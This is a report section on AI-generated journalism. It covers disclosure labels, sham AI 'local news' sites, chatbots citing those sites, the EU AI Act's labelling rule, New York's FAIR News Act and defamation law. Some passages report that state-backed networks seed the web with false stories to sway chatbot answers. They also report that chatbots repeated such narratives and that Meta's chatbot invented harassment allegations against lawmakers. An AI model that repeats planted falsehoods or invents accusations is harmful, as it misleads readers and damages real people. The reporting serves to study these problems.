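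Covert advertising accounted for five of the German council's 19 reprimands in March 2026 and two of 14 in December 2023. Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung*, from the June 2026 session, describes a Munich free paper that ran twelve pages of party advertising in the style of its own articles. The Swiss council found four breaches of the rule against covert advertising in 2025. These figures come from complaints, so they show that outlets still break the rule but not how often.

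Some outlets use labels that conceal what an article is. The Dithmarscher Landeszeitung, a regional daily, labelled a page promoting local shops a "special publication", which the German council ruled was not an adequate label for advertising. "AI-influenced" could similarly conceal that a model wrote an article. Another magazine, TV Digital, argued that a sister brand was responsible for its health section, in which single products stood out, but the council held the magazine's own editors responsible. Editors who buy in AI-written supplements should expect the same ruling.

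Readers often miss even honest labels. In a 2016 study, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans of the University of Georgia showed 242 people a sponsored article with a disclosure, and 17 recognised it as advertising. Labels with the words "advertising" or "sponsored" worked better than vaguer ones. In a second, eye-tracking experiment, 90% noticed a disclosure in the middle of the article, 60% at the bottom and 40% at the top. People who recognised the advertising thought less of the article, which gave publishers a reason to choose vaguer wording and less noticeable positions.

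Michelle Amazeen and Chris Vargo later found that the disclosure often disappeared when people shared sponsored articles on Twitter. AI labels for text will have the same problem, since a link preview usually shows only a headline, a picture and a summary.

In one respect, undisclosed AI use is harder to police than undisclosed advertising. A sponsored article leaves an invoice, and at least two companies know about the deal. An AI draft may leave no record outside the reporter's chatbot account, and there may be no advertiser, accountant or rival bidder who could reveal it.

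## Can newsroom standards reach sites built to deceive?

Press councils, contracts and certificates put pressure on publishers that have something to lose. Sham news sites imitate news outlets but have no real newsroom, and their operators run them for advertising money or propaganda. Voluntary standards can't bind these operators directly, but they could still reduce the harm if search engines, advertisers, chatbots and readers used them to tell honest outlets from fakes.

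### How the sites make money and win influence

A sham news site is cheap to start. According to PetaPixel's *These Reporters Working at Local Florida News Website Were Actually AI-Generated* (2026), a $10 domain name and a text prompt are enough for an AI assistant to produce a "local news" site with a mission statement, a masthead, and invented reporters who have biographies and email addresses. Filling it with articles costs little more. Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French site Next who has tracked such sites since early 2024, told Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, that they translate articles from real outlets such as Politico or paraphrase them to avoid accusations of duplicating content.

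Most of the operators specialise in getting websites to rank well in search engines. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, reports that they earn money from advertising and from backlinks, links that make another website look more important to a search engine. For advertising, they mainly target Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Automated systems place the adverts regardless of the site's quality, so well-known brands unknowingly pay for sham sites. Manach says two operators earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site on Discover. He thinks Google's algorithm counted the long time people spent on a deceptive article as interest, when they were scrutinising it to complain.

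Other operators want to win votes. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (October 2026), Huo describes asking ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan congressional race cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon looks like a local paper, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a close race, within a wider group of 37. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 test responses, about half of the total. Nobody has established who runs the sites. Even if every fact in the Beacon's stories were correct, the site would still mislead readers about who published them and why.

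### How many there are

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells its ratings, keeps a running count of what it calls AI content farms. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, list four conditions for inclusion:

- AI clearly produces a substantial part of the site's content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in many articles.
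- An average reader could assume that journalists wrote it.
- The site does not clearly disclose that AI produces its content.

The count stood at 3,006 sites in 16 languages on 17 March 2026, and Jordaan puts it at 3,749 in July. Since March, Pangram's detector has flagged sites with a lot of AI text, and NewsGuard's analysts have then removed the false positives, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. An error on one article matters less here than in a newspaper audit, because the detector judges a whole site.

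This method probably undercounts the sites. Careless operators are the easiest to catch, since a leftover error message is good evidence that nobody read the article. Analysts also need time to identify sites. The Decoder put growth in March at 300 to 500 sites a month, but the count rose by fewer than 200 a month from March to July. The fourth condition also excludes a site once it adds a clear AI notice, even if its stories are as false as before.

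Manach had found about 75 sites by May 2024, 1,000 by February 2025 and 15,000 in French alone by July 2026, four times NewsGuard's total for all languages. He looks at how many articles an author publishes and at what hours, whether the author exists, who owns the site, and which other sites share its owner or advertising account. He doesn't use detectors because he considers them too error-prone. His method catches operators who edit their text, but it relies on one journalist's judgement. It also counts web addresses, not audiences. Fewer than 300 operators launched more than three quarters of the sites, and the largest networks exist mainly to supply links.

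Audience figures give a better idea of the harm. *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026), from GESTE, a French association of online publishers, reports on 232 sites from Next's list that Google Discover or Microsoft's news portal MSN recommended. They had 23 million visitors in April 2026, nearly 40% of the French population, up from 15.7 million the previous October. Most were over 50. But a visitor may have opened only one article all month, and visitors viewed a third as many pages as visitors to traditional media. Next's list covers sites with mostly AI-generated content, so some may have a real newsroom.

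### The Argonaut and the South Florida Standard

In their audit of American newspapers, Russell and colleagues came across the Argonaut, whose articles were all AI-generated, only because a directory of newspaper websites listed it. They searched online for the author of one article, then for the rest of the staff, and found no trace of any of them.

A detector that wrongly flags one human article in a thousand is very unlikely to flag every article on a site by mistake. The Argonaut's purpose is less clear. Russell and colleagues draw no conclusions about anyone's intent, and they don't identify an owner or report a false story. The site did hide who wrote its articles, partly by inventing a staff. The directory listed it alongside real newspapers, so software that relied on the directory would have treated it as a real newspaper.

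Reporters found out much more about a similar site, the South Florida Standard, which described itself as "independent, locally owned". Harrison Dupré, in *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down*, writes that a joint investigation by the Florida Trib and the podcast Question Everything found that all the site's writers were fake. According to PetaPixel, the reporters used the site's code to trace it to Drew Chapin, a former start-up chief executive who had pleaded guilty to defrauding investors in 2021. Chapin was helping other people convicted of white-collar crimes to repair their reputations online by publishing a "counternarrative", and operated 17 similar websites around the United States. The site's administrator said that the names on it were randomly generated. The Standard closed after the reporters exposed it.

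### A Russian network of American local papers

John Mark Dougan, an American, fled to Moscow while under investigation for computer hacking and extortion. By 2024, according to NewsGuard, a network around him had 167 websites that posed as local news outlets and regularly published false stories serving Russian interests before the American elections.

NewsGuard then tested whether the stories had reached chatbots by asking ten leading ones, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, about false narratives from the network. Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) reports that the chatbots repeated the narratives 32% of the time and cited Dougan's sites and invented claims on YouTube as reliable sources. A false story on a site with hardly any readers can therefore reach the public through a chatbot that searches the web. It also gains credibility, because the chatbot's answer cites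 what looks like a local newspaper.

The New York Times ran a front-page story about the Dougan network a month before the test. That coverage would have been a disaster for an honest newspaper, but the Dougan sites' stories were still appearing in chatbots' answers weeks later.

Other states have copied the method. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard told the Miami Herald columnist Oppenheimer that Russia and Iran had created hundreds of fake local news sites, and that such sites are meant to produce enough false text to influence chatbots' answers.

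### Why the operators ignore voluntary standards

Fear of losing readers if it is caught can push an ordinary outlet to disclose its use of AI. A sham site has almost nothing to lose from exposure. Its visitors mostly arrive from a recommendation and don't know its name, so few of them would hear of a scandal or remember it. If the domain becomes notorious, the operator can buy another for $10. But disclosure would ruin the site, which works only because it looks like a newspaper. The operator behind the invented sale of Alder Bridge's swimming pool, for example, would gain nothing by joining a press council.

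Publicity does sometimes work. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media, which buys such sites and fills them with AI text, stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by Futurism, though this may be temporary. A company that has paid for established titles can lose that investment, so publicity works better against it than against somebody with a prompt and a new domain.

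Some operators exploit the reputation of a defunct newspaper. The Ashland Daily Tidings, an Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, closed in 2023. Almost immediately, a website using its name appeared, listing eight reporters. InvestigateWest's *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism* reports that one of them, Minihane, seemed to have travelled more than 1,200 miles in a month to write ten stories. The real Minihane is a British writer who had been to Oregon once, on holiday.

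Operators can also copy the signs of good practice. Hoodline, which covers 25 American cities, published AI articles under invented names. Miami New Times reports that Hoodline removed the made-up biographies and portraits but kept the names. Techdirt's *Yet Another Company Caught Using ‘AI’ To Quietly Create Fake Journalists* notes that Hoodline later added a small "AI" badge, which did not tell readers whether the authors existed. Labels meant for software are just as easy to fake. The Kalamazoo Beacon's source code labels its campaign material as "news articles", which anyone can type into a web page.

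A sham site can copy a certifier's badge but can't add itself to the certifier's list, so a fake badge is easier to catch if someone checks the list. Few readers will do that, but a search engine could check it for every article it ranks.

### Search rankings and advertising

If platforms ranked certified outlets higher, the sham sites could lose most of their audience. More than 60% of the traffic to the French sites came from Google and 17% from Meta. The operators design their articles for Google Discover, and in the summer of 2025, by Manach's count, almost a fifth of the 1,000 news sites that Discover recommended most were AI-generated.

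Huo's test suggests that ranking decisions make a difference. ChatGPT cited the sites promoting Democrats, while Google's products avoided promoting those sites. This is evidence for careful ranking in general, but it doesn't show that Google used certificates or that certificates would have worked any better.

Advertisers can avoid funding sham sites by using a blocklist or an approved list. NewsGuard (2026) sells a blocklist, a live data feed that warns advertisers and platforms about content farms. The weakness of a blocklist is delay. If a new site earns $300 a day and is listed after 30 days, it has already earned $9,000 from a $10 domain, and the operator can start again. Even if it were listed after three days, it would have earned $900. An approved list avoids this problem because a new site earns nothing until somebody has examined it, but it also cuts off every honest outlet that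 nobody has examined.

Neither list would affect operators who don't need adverts. Dougan's network was meant to gain influence, the Beacon was meant to win votes, and the South Florida Standard served people who wanted to hide their convictions. Sites that sell backlinks would also be unaffected.

### Chatbots that choose their sources

About one in ten American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard tests in which the top ten chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year before. Rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Pi.

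A more careful test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), used 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran supplied by NewsGuard. The researchers turned each into a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time and left it unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, mainly because of Microsoft Bing's summaries. NPR used different questions and scoring from the earlier tests, so the figures don't show how much chatbots have improved.

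The test offers some support for choosing sources more strictly. Claude's answers were more likely to cite state-aligned media when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. Those sources may not have caused the failures, because a story that only propagandists have covered will lead to both bad sources and a bad answer. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich similarly reports that AI tools give more inaccurate information where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Honest outlets can therefore help by covering a subject, whether or not they hold a certificate. In places that have lost their newspaper, a site like the Beacon may have little competition on local politics.

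Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* that NewsGuard's chatbot takes the strict approach of answering only from about 12,000 sources the company's journalists have rated generally reliable, and shares revenue with the publishers it cites. It would not cite the Beacon unless NewsGuard had approved it. But people have to choose this chatbot over ChatGPT, and those who do probably already worry about sources.

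### Readers who look for a named editor

Sham sites already name staff, so they could still deceive readers who had learned from honest outlets to expect a named editor and a way to reach them. The South Florida Standard listed a full staff, and Manach has found operators who create fake LinkedIn profiles for their invented journalists. A name helps only readers who check whether the person exists, and few will do that for an article they found in a feed.

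Software could check sites for readers. Next offers a free browser extension that shows a warning on the sites Manach has identified. But a similar tool had little measurable effect in a large field experiment. For *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,337 Americans and asked some of them to install NewsGuard's extension, which puts reliability ratings beside links in search results and social media feeds. They also tracked the browsing of 968 participants. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much people read from unreliable sources, and people were no better at recognising popular false claims. There was only suggestive evidence that the heaviest readers of unreliable sites moved towards better ones.

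The average may hide a benefit to people who often visit unreliable sites, since most people rarely do. The experiment also predates the surge in AI-generated sites, which now reach people who aren't looking for them. Even so, it suggests that ratings will work better if platforms use them to decide what to show than if readers see them beside a link.

### What happens to small honest outlets

Certification favours large publishers because much of the work is the same for outlets of any size. Suppose the questionnaire and audit take 80 hours. A newsroom of two would have to stop reporting for a week, while one of 200 would lose 1% of a week's work. If platforms and advertisers then favoured certified outlets, the small newsroom would lose traffic and income to competitors that may be no more honest.

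Few outlets have yet passed the Journalism Trust Initiative's audit, so a platform that showed only certified news would remove nearly all of the honest sites along with the sham ones.

Ratings by outsiders are less exclusive because outlets don't have to apply or pay, so NewsGuard can cover 12,000 approved sources. But they give the rater a lot of power. NewsGuard scores outlets out of 100 and has offered its scores to AI companies since 2023. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, objects that it rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources. If chatbots and advertisers all relied on one company's scores, a mistake or bias in those scores would affect how all of them treated an outlet. Using several raters with published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this risk but not remove it.

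A better approach is to count a certificate in an outlet's favour but not count the lack of one against it. Platforms could then demote sites on positive evidence of fakery, using checks like Manach's on whether the reporters exist, who owns the site, and whether one person seems to publish hundreds of articles a day. A newsroom of two real people would pass without a certificate. Some large publishers might fail, since Manach says that half of the journalists on some websites of one of France's three main internet media groups did not exist.

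## Which laws require news publishers to disclose AI use?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a competent person has checked it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. New York's legislature passed a labelling bill without that exemption in June 2026, but the governor had not signed it by early November. China's rules are broader than both.

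### Which text the EU rule catches

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires "deployers" to disclose AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers are the companies and people who use an AI system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

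The Commission treats a text as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, even behind a paywall. The text must aim to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, so both reporting and guest columns count. Its subject must matter to society and merit public debate, at a local level or above. Politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment and consumer safety qualify, as does any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate.

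Most serious news therefore falls under the rule. The Commission's examples of what it covers include a storm warning from a weather institute and a lifestyle site's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. Fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions fall outside it, and Lisa's AI-generated pasta recipes probably would too. A football report is harder to classify, because none of the Commission's examples comes from sport.

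A chatbot's news summary is not published text if only the person who asked for it can see it. Answers from Aftonbladet's chatbot would therefore need no text label. A separate part of Article 50 requires a chatbot's provider to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

The duty falls on the media company, not on the journalists it employs. The company also remains responsible when freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control. But the Commission says that a firm is not a deployer if it commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. If the same reasoning applies to news, a newspaper that bought a finished supplement, as the Chicago Sun-Times did with its summer reading list, would not have to label it, but the supplier would. This gap could be large, because many of the known failures began with outside contributors.

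Publishers outside the EU have the same duty if they direct or authorise distribution in the EU. The Commission counts posting a deepfake on the open internet as meeting this condition. It gives no such example for text, so it is unclear whether a small American newspaper's website would meet it.

### Checked text needs no label

A publisher can leave out the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

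The Commission takes human review to mean that somebody with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it in practice. A spellcheck, a written policy, a review by another AI system or an editor's cursory approval is not enough. An outlet that approved an AI tool and sampled its output might therefore satisfy the declaration under the Media Freedom Act but would not meet these requirements.

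Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission says the name and contact details of whoever holds it should be easy to find. An ordinary newspaper's imprint already meets this condition.

A publisher loses the exemption if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text. In the EU, stories that McClatchy's tool rewrote would keep the exemption if the reporters who reviewed them also checked the facts. A newsroom that ran such a tool after the last human check would have to label every version the tool produced.

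Outlets may cite their existing editorial processes and professional standards as proof that they meet these conditions. Press codes and newsroom policies, though otherwise voluntary, can therefore help decide whether a publisher has broken the law, but even a good policy does not protect a newsroom that ignores it.

### The council story under the test

The Commission's first example of text that needs a label is an AI-generated summary, on a newspaper's website, of a human-written article about a town council's decision. The Alder Bridge case is almost identical.

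Suppose Alder Bridge is in the EU, and a reporter writes a story about a council vote while AI writes the three-sentence summary above it. The rule applies to the summary because it is published, it informs readers, and a council vote is a matter of public interest. This is true even though the summary is short and a person wrote the story below it.

The site must then show that it qualifies for the exemption. If an editor compares the three-sentence summary with the story and the minutes before publication, and the site names its publisher, the summary needs no label. It does need one if the editor only corrects a comma, or if the site's software writes the summary after the editor has approved the article, because nobody has then examined the summary. If the editor checks the summary and the software later rewrites it for a phone alert, the alert needs a label even though the original did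 not.

Suppose the summary contains the invented quotation from the councillor Ruth Amberley, and the editor reads it and leaves it in without opening the minutes. The site has broken the law by publishing without a label, because nobody checked the facts. If the editor did compare the summary with the minutes but missed that line, readers would see the same page, but the exemption would probably hold, because the Commission requires editors to check the facts, but not to catch every error.

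The version that a language model wrote entirely from the minutes and an editor checked could also appear under a staff reporter's name without any notice, because Article 50(4) does not require publishers to disclose AI use once somebody has checked the text.

### Placement, icons and fines

When a text needs a label, the label must appear where readers first see the text, which the Commission takes to mean the start. People must be able to notice it without special tools or extra steps, so a line in the terms of use or under several menus is not enough. A notice at the foot of the article, like the New England Times', would probably fail. So would a notice that appears only when the cursor passes over an icon, a kind that most readers missed in the Trusting News test. The Commission also expects publishers to take proportionate steps, such as including terms in their contracts, to keep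 the label visible when partners distribute the text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, offers a way to comply. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. One part of the code is for AI companies and covers machine-readable marks such as watermarks. The other is for those who publish the output and covers the design and placement of labels and how to handle text that people have reviewed. An annex supplies an EU icon in three variants.

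Signing the code and using the icon are both voluntary. The benefit of signing is less paperwork. If the Commission assesses the code as adequate, regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Publishers that don't sign are expected to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them with the code, and may face more requests for information. Regulators can also count a publisher's commitments under the code in its favour when they set a fine.

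The duty to label news text applied in full from 2 August 2026, with no grace period for publishers, though AI companies had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to systems already on the market. The labelling duty also covers text that AI wrote before 2 August if it was published afterwards.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €30 million, and a local site with a turnover of €400,000 up to €12,000. National authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Like press councils, they will receive few complaints about AI use that readers can't see.

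### What a legal label tells readers

Article 50(4) requires a label on AI-generated text only if nobody has checked it properly or nobody takes responsibility for it. A required label is therefore a worse sign than it seems to readers, who tend to take it to mean that software wrote the article. Readers can't tell from a missing label whether AI wrote the text.

Voluntary labels make it harder for readers to tell whether an article was checked. Suppose European outlets publish 1,000 AI-generated articles and check 800 of them. If they label only what the law requires, 200 articles carry labels, all of them unchecked. If they also label a quarter of the checked articles, 400 articles carry labels, and half of those have been checked. To be open without looking careless, an outlet would have to add that an editor checked the facts, which an icon alone can't convey.

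The best argument for the design is that it penalises publishers for skipping the check, not for using AI. A label makes readers trust an outlet somewhat less, but the outlet can avoid the label by spending 40 minutes checking the text against the council's minutes. Readers' distrust is then directed at unchecked text, where it is deserved. The design also fits the German Press Council's view that the choice of tools makes no difference, and the state doesn't have to dictate wording to editors who take responsibility for their copy.

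Exempting human-reviewed text from disclosure conflicts with what readers have asked for. Most people in the Pew survey and the Dutch focus groups wanted to know when AI was used, and neither group made an exception for checked text. Human review also fails often enough, as it did at CNET, that the exemption will cover many false articles.

Another weakness of the exemption is that each outlet decides for itself whether its check was good enough. Checking properly takes time and labelling reduces trust, but falsely claiming to have checked carries no risk unless a regulator asks for proof. Careful reading leaves no more evidence than skimming, so the exemption would be much harder to abuse if outlets had to record who compared which facts with which source.

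The rule is four months old, and there is little evidence yet of how European outlets have applied it. Most of that evidence comes from Germany, where the broadcasters have joint labelling guidelines but the Press Council has rejected a general duty to label AI text. The law may add little. For example, if Tagesspiegel published its AI-composed columns today, they would need no label as long as an editor had checked them, because the publisher is responsible for them.

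### New York's FAIR News Act

The New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, began as a much broader bill. The 2025 version published by the New York State Senate would have required publishers to label AI content, have a human worker review it before publication, and tell staff which AI tools they used. It would also have barred them from cutting jobs or hours through generative AI. The legislature kept only the label requirement. The EU, by contrast, lets publishers skip the label if they review their copy.

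The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) applies to news content available in New York that is "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. Such content must carry a conspicuous notice at the top of the page, or a spoken one at the start of a recording. "News media" includes weather, traffic, sports and entertainment, as well as newsletters and podcasts. The law would therefore cover AI-written match reports, which the EU rule may not cover.

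Content eligible for copyright registration doesn't need the notice. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, explains that works generated wholly by AI get no copyright in the United States because they have no human author. Using AI as an aid, or including some AI-generated material in a larger human work, does not remove protection from the whole. The notice would therefore mainly apply to text that a model wrote and a person barely changed.

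The state's attorney general would enforce the law and could subpoena publishers. A court could order a publisher to stop breaking the law even if nobody was shown to have suffered harm, and could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. The text is unclear on whether each article counts as a separate offence. If it does, the penalties for 20 unlabelled articles would be up to $96,000.

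The table compares the two laws on five versions of the Alder Bridge story. The New York answers are only the most likely readings, because no court has interpreted the act.

| How the site made the text | EU label? | New York label? |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the whole story and nobody read it | Yes | Yes |
| AI wrote the whole story; an editor checked every fact and changed nothing | No | Yes |
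| A reporter wrote the story; nobody checked the AI summary above it | Yes | Probably not, if the page counts as one work |
| A reporter thoroughly reworked an AI draft but did not check its quotations | Probably | Probably not |
| AI translated a reporter's story and an editor checked the translation | No | Unclear |

Whether a story needs an AI label depends on whether somebody checked the text under the EU rule, and on whether a person wrote it under the New York rule. New York's rule is therefore better for stories that hide their AI origin, and the EU's is better for unintentional errors. Neither rule requires a label on both an AI-written story that somebody checked and an AI draft that a person reworked but that contains a false quotation.

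### Has the governor signed it?

New York's FAIR News Act passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). On 4 November, *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) listed it among 388 bills awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul. NYPIRG, the New York advocacy group that published the list, urged her to approve the act. She has until 31 December to sign or veto it, according to Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). The act would take effect on the sixtieth day after becoming law, which would be 1 March 2027 if she signs it on 31 December.

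This bill is easy to confuse with another AI bill that Hochul vetoed in November. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that the vetoed bill would have made AI platforms warn users that their output might be inaccurate. It would have placed no duty on publishers. Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them.

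That veto is still a bad sign for the FAIR News Act. The warning bill had also passed almost unanimously, and Hochul objected that its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" might violate free-speech protections by covering artistic work. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it regulates the press, whose speech American courts strongly protect.

Hochul could also sign the act on condition that lawmakers change it. Clark (2026) reports in *Full list* that she approved at least five of the 61 bills she decided on in late November in return for a promise of amendments next year. An amendment could define "substantially", the word the act's critics attack most.

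### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because choosing what goes into a newspaper is the editors' job. Calvert expects courts to judge the FAIR News Act under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

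Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal aid group for journalists, told Ethics and Journalism that the act makes news outlets carry the government's preferred message. Rottman argues that singling out one technology forces journalists to take a position in a public controversy, and fears that officials could use the injunctions to censor outlets they dislike. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, warns that outlets might hold back critical coverage of the attorney general, who would decide whether to investigate them.

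Supporters reply that the law only holds outlets to what they already promise. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the journalists' union, points out that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. WGA East, a writers' union, calls the act a "common-sense, legally sound guardrail". The required notice is a single factual sentence that leaves editors free to publish what they like, whereas the Florida law gave politicians space in newspapers.

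Supporters can also point to New York's advertising law, which has required ads to disclose AI-generated performers since June, according to the Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated ‘synthetic performers’* (2026). But advertising is commercial speech, which has weaker protection than journalism, so a court could uphold that law and still strike down this one.

The claim that the notice takes sides in a controversy is fairly weak, because whether AI wrote an article is a question of fact. The state would have more trouble showing that the notice achieves lawmakers' aims. The act's opening section states that AI content is often false or plagiarised, but the act would require a notice on accurate AI stories and not on inaccurate human ones. Publishers' lawyers would surely cite the headline experiments, in which an AI label lowered belief in true stories about as much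 as in false ones. The act's other aim, preserving human news work, has little to do with informing readers.

The New York State Broadcasters Association's *NY Legislative Update* similarly objects that the act creates liability for using AI rather than for inaccuracy. It adds that a station could be liable for a national or foreign report without knowing that the supplier had used AI. An outlet can reduce that risk by asking its suppliers whether they used AI, but the King Features and AdVon cases show that a supplier's assurance can be unreliable.

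### Vague wording and small newsrooms

The act does not define "substantially". Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, told Ethics and Journalism that an outlet acting in good faith could break the law without knowing where the line is. The vagueness is a separate constitutional problem, because courts can strike down a law on speech that gives people too little notice of what it forbids.

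Critics disagree about how much the copyright exception would help. The Broadcasters Association thinks the law may have little practical effect because nearly everything on air is eligible for copyright. Spence Purnell, in the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), argues that newsrooms would face an unsettled question of copyright law for every article, image and broadcast. Purnell expects them either to label everything to be safe or to stop using AI, and expects small outlets to suffer most because they can't afford lawyers.

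The broadcasters are probably closer to the truth for most stories, since a reporter who writes an article and uses AI to transcribe the interviews is clearly its author. Purnell's worry applies to lightly edited AI drafts, which are what the sponsors want readers to know about. Small papers published most of the AI text found in the American audit, so they would be hurt most by mistakes in such cases. The attorney general can investigate how a story was produced before anyone knows whether the exception applies, so even an outlet with a good defence might have to answer a subpoena.

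Ethics and Journalism reports that no other state bill on AI in news has got as far as New York's, and Calvert notes that supporters expect to introduce the same language in other states.

### China and Britain

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, not just news. AI service providers must add a visible label and hidden metadata that identifies the service. Anyone who posts AI content online must declare it. Platforms must check for the metadata and add their own notice, marking content as "suspected" AI if they find only traces of AI generation. The measures also forbid removing or forging labels. They make no exception for text that an editor has reviewed, so an editor who checked every fact in an AI-written story would still have to declare it. The system relies on platforms that the state already supervises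 closely, which makes it a poor model for countries where the press is independent.

Britain has no equivalent duty for publishers, and its campaigners for AI transparency have mostly focused on technology companies. In 2025 the House of Lords, led by the film director Beeban Kidron, repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used to train their models. News publishers backed the amendments because their articles were among those works. The House of Commons rejected them, and the final act only required the government to report on the subject. A private member's bill by another peer, Chris Holmes, would have required clear labelling on any product or service involving AI, which is closer to a label for readers. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

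## Do legal penalties deter deceptive publication better than professional standards?

Courts can penalise publishers far more heavily than press councils can, but most false news is legal, especially in the United States, and the operators of the worst sites often live where no court can reach them. Labelling laws punish publishers for hiding how they made a text, while defamation, consumer-protection and false-news laws punish them for what it claims.

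### What a defamation claim needs

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages the reputation of an identifiable person or company. In the United States, the person suing must also prove that the publisher was at fault. Private people must usually prove negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", and the Supreme Court soon extended the test to other public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it does not require spite. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to the test from the lawyer Alan Dershowitz, Techdirt reported.

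Most AI mistakes in newspapers couldn't support a defamation claim. Hardly anyone would think less of a councillor for calling the closure of a swimming pool heartbreaking, as Ruth Amberley does in the invented quotation from Alder Bridge. Crediting Isabel Allende with a novel she didn't write harms nobody's reputation either. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words amounts to knowing falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning. A quotation that an AI tool makes up from a politician's known views will often preserve their meaning.

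The invented report that the council secretly sold the pool to the mayor's brother is different, because it accuses identifiable people of corruption. The mayor could easily prove actual malice because the author made the story up, but finding the author would be hard.

### Is careless use of AI reckless?

Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, imagines a reporter who asks a chatbot about a well-known college football player. The chatbot answers that police arrested the player for drunk driving, when they actually arrested another player with the same name. The reporter prints the claim without checking it.

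If the player counts as a private person, the newspaper will probably lose, since a careful reporter would look for a police or court record before reporting an arrest. If the player counts as a public figure, the case depends on what the reporter thought. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a reckless publisher is one who had serious doubts about the truth of the story. The test therefore protects a reporter who believed the chatbot completely better than one who had doubts and published anyway.

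The player could answer that nobody can honestly trust a chatbot that much. Under the same ruling, a publisher can't rely on a claim of good faith when there were obvious reasons to doubt the source. Chatbots display warnings about their mistakes, and newsroom policies such as Quanta's tell staff to treat AI output as unvetted. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court also accepted deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice. A reporter who didn't open the police record because they suspected it would undermine the story would therefore risk a finding of actual malice. Forgetting to check the record would be careless, but carelessness alone doesn't meet the test.

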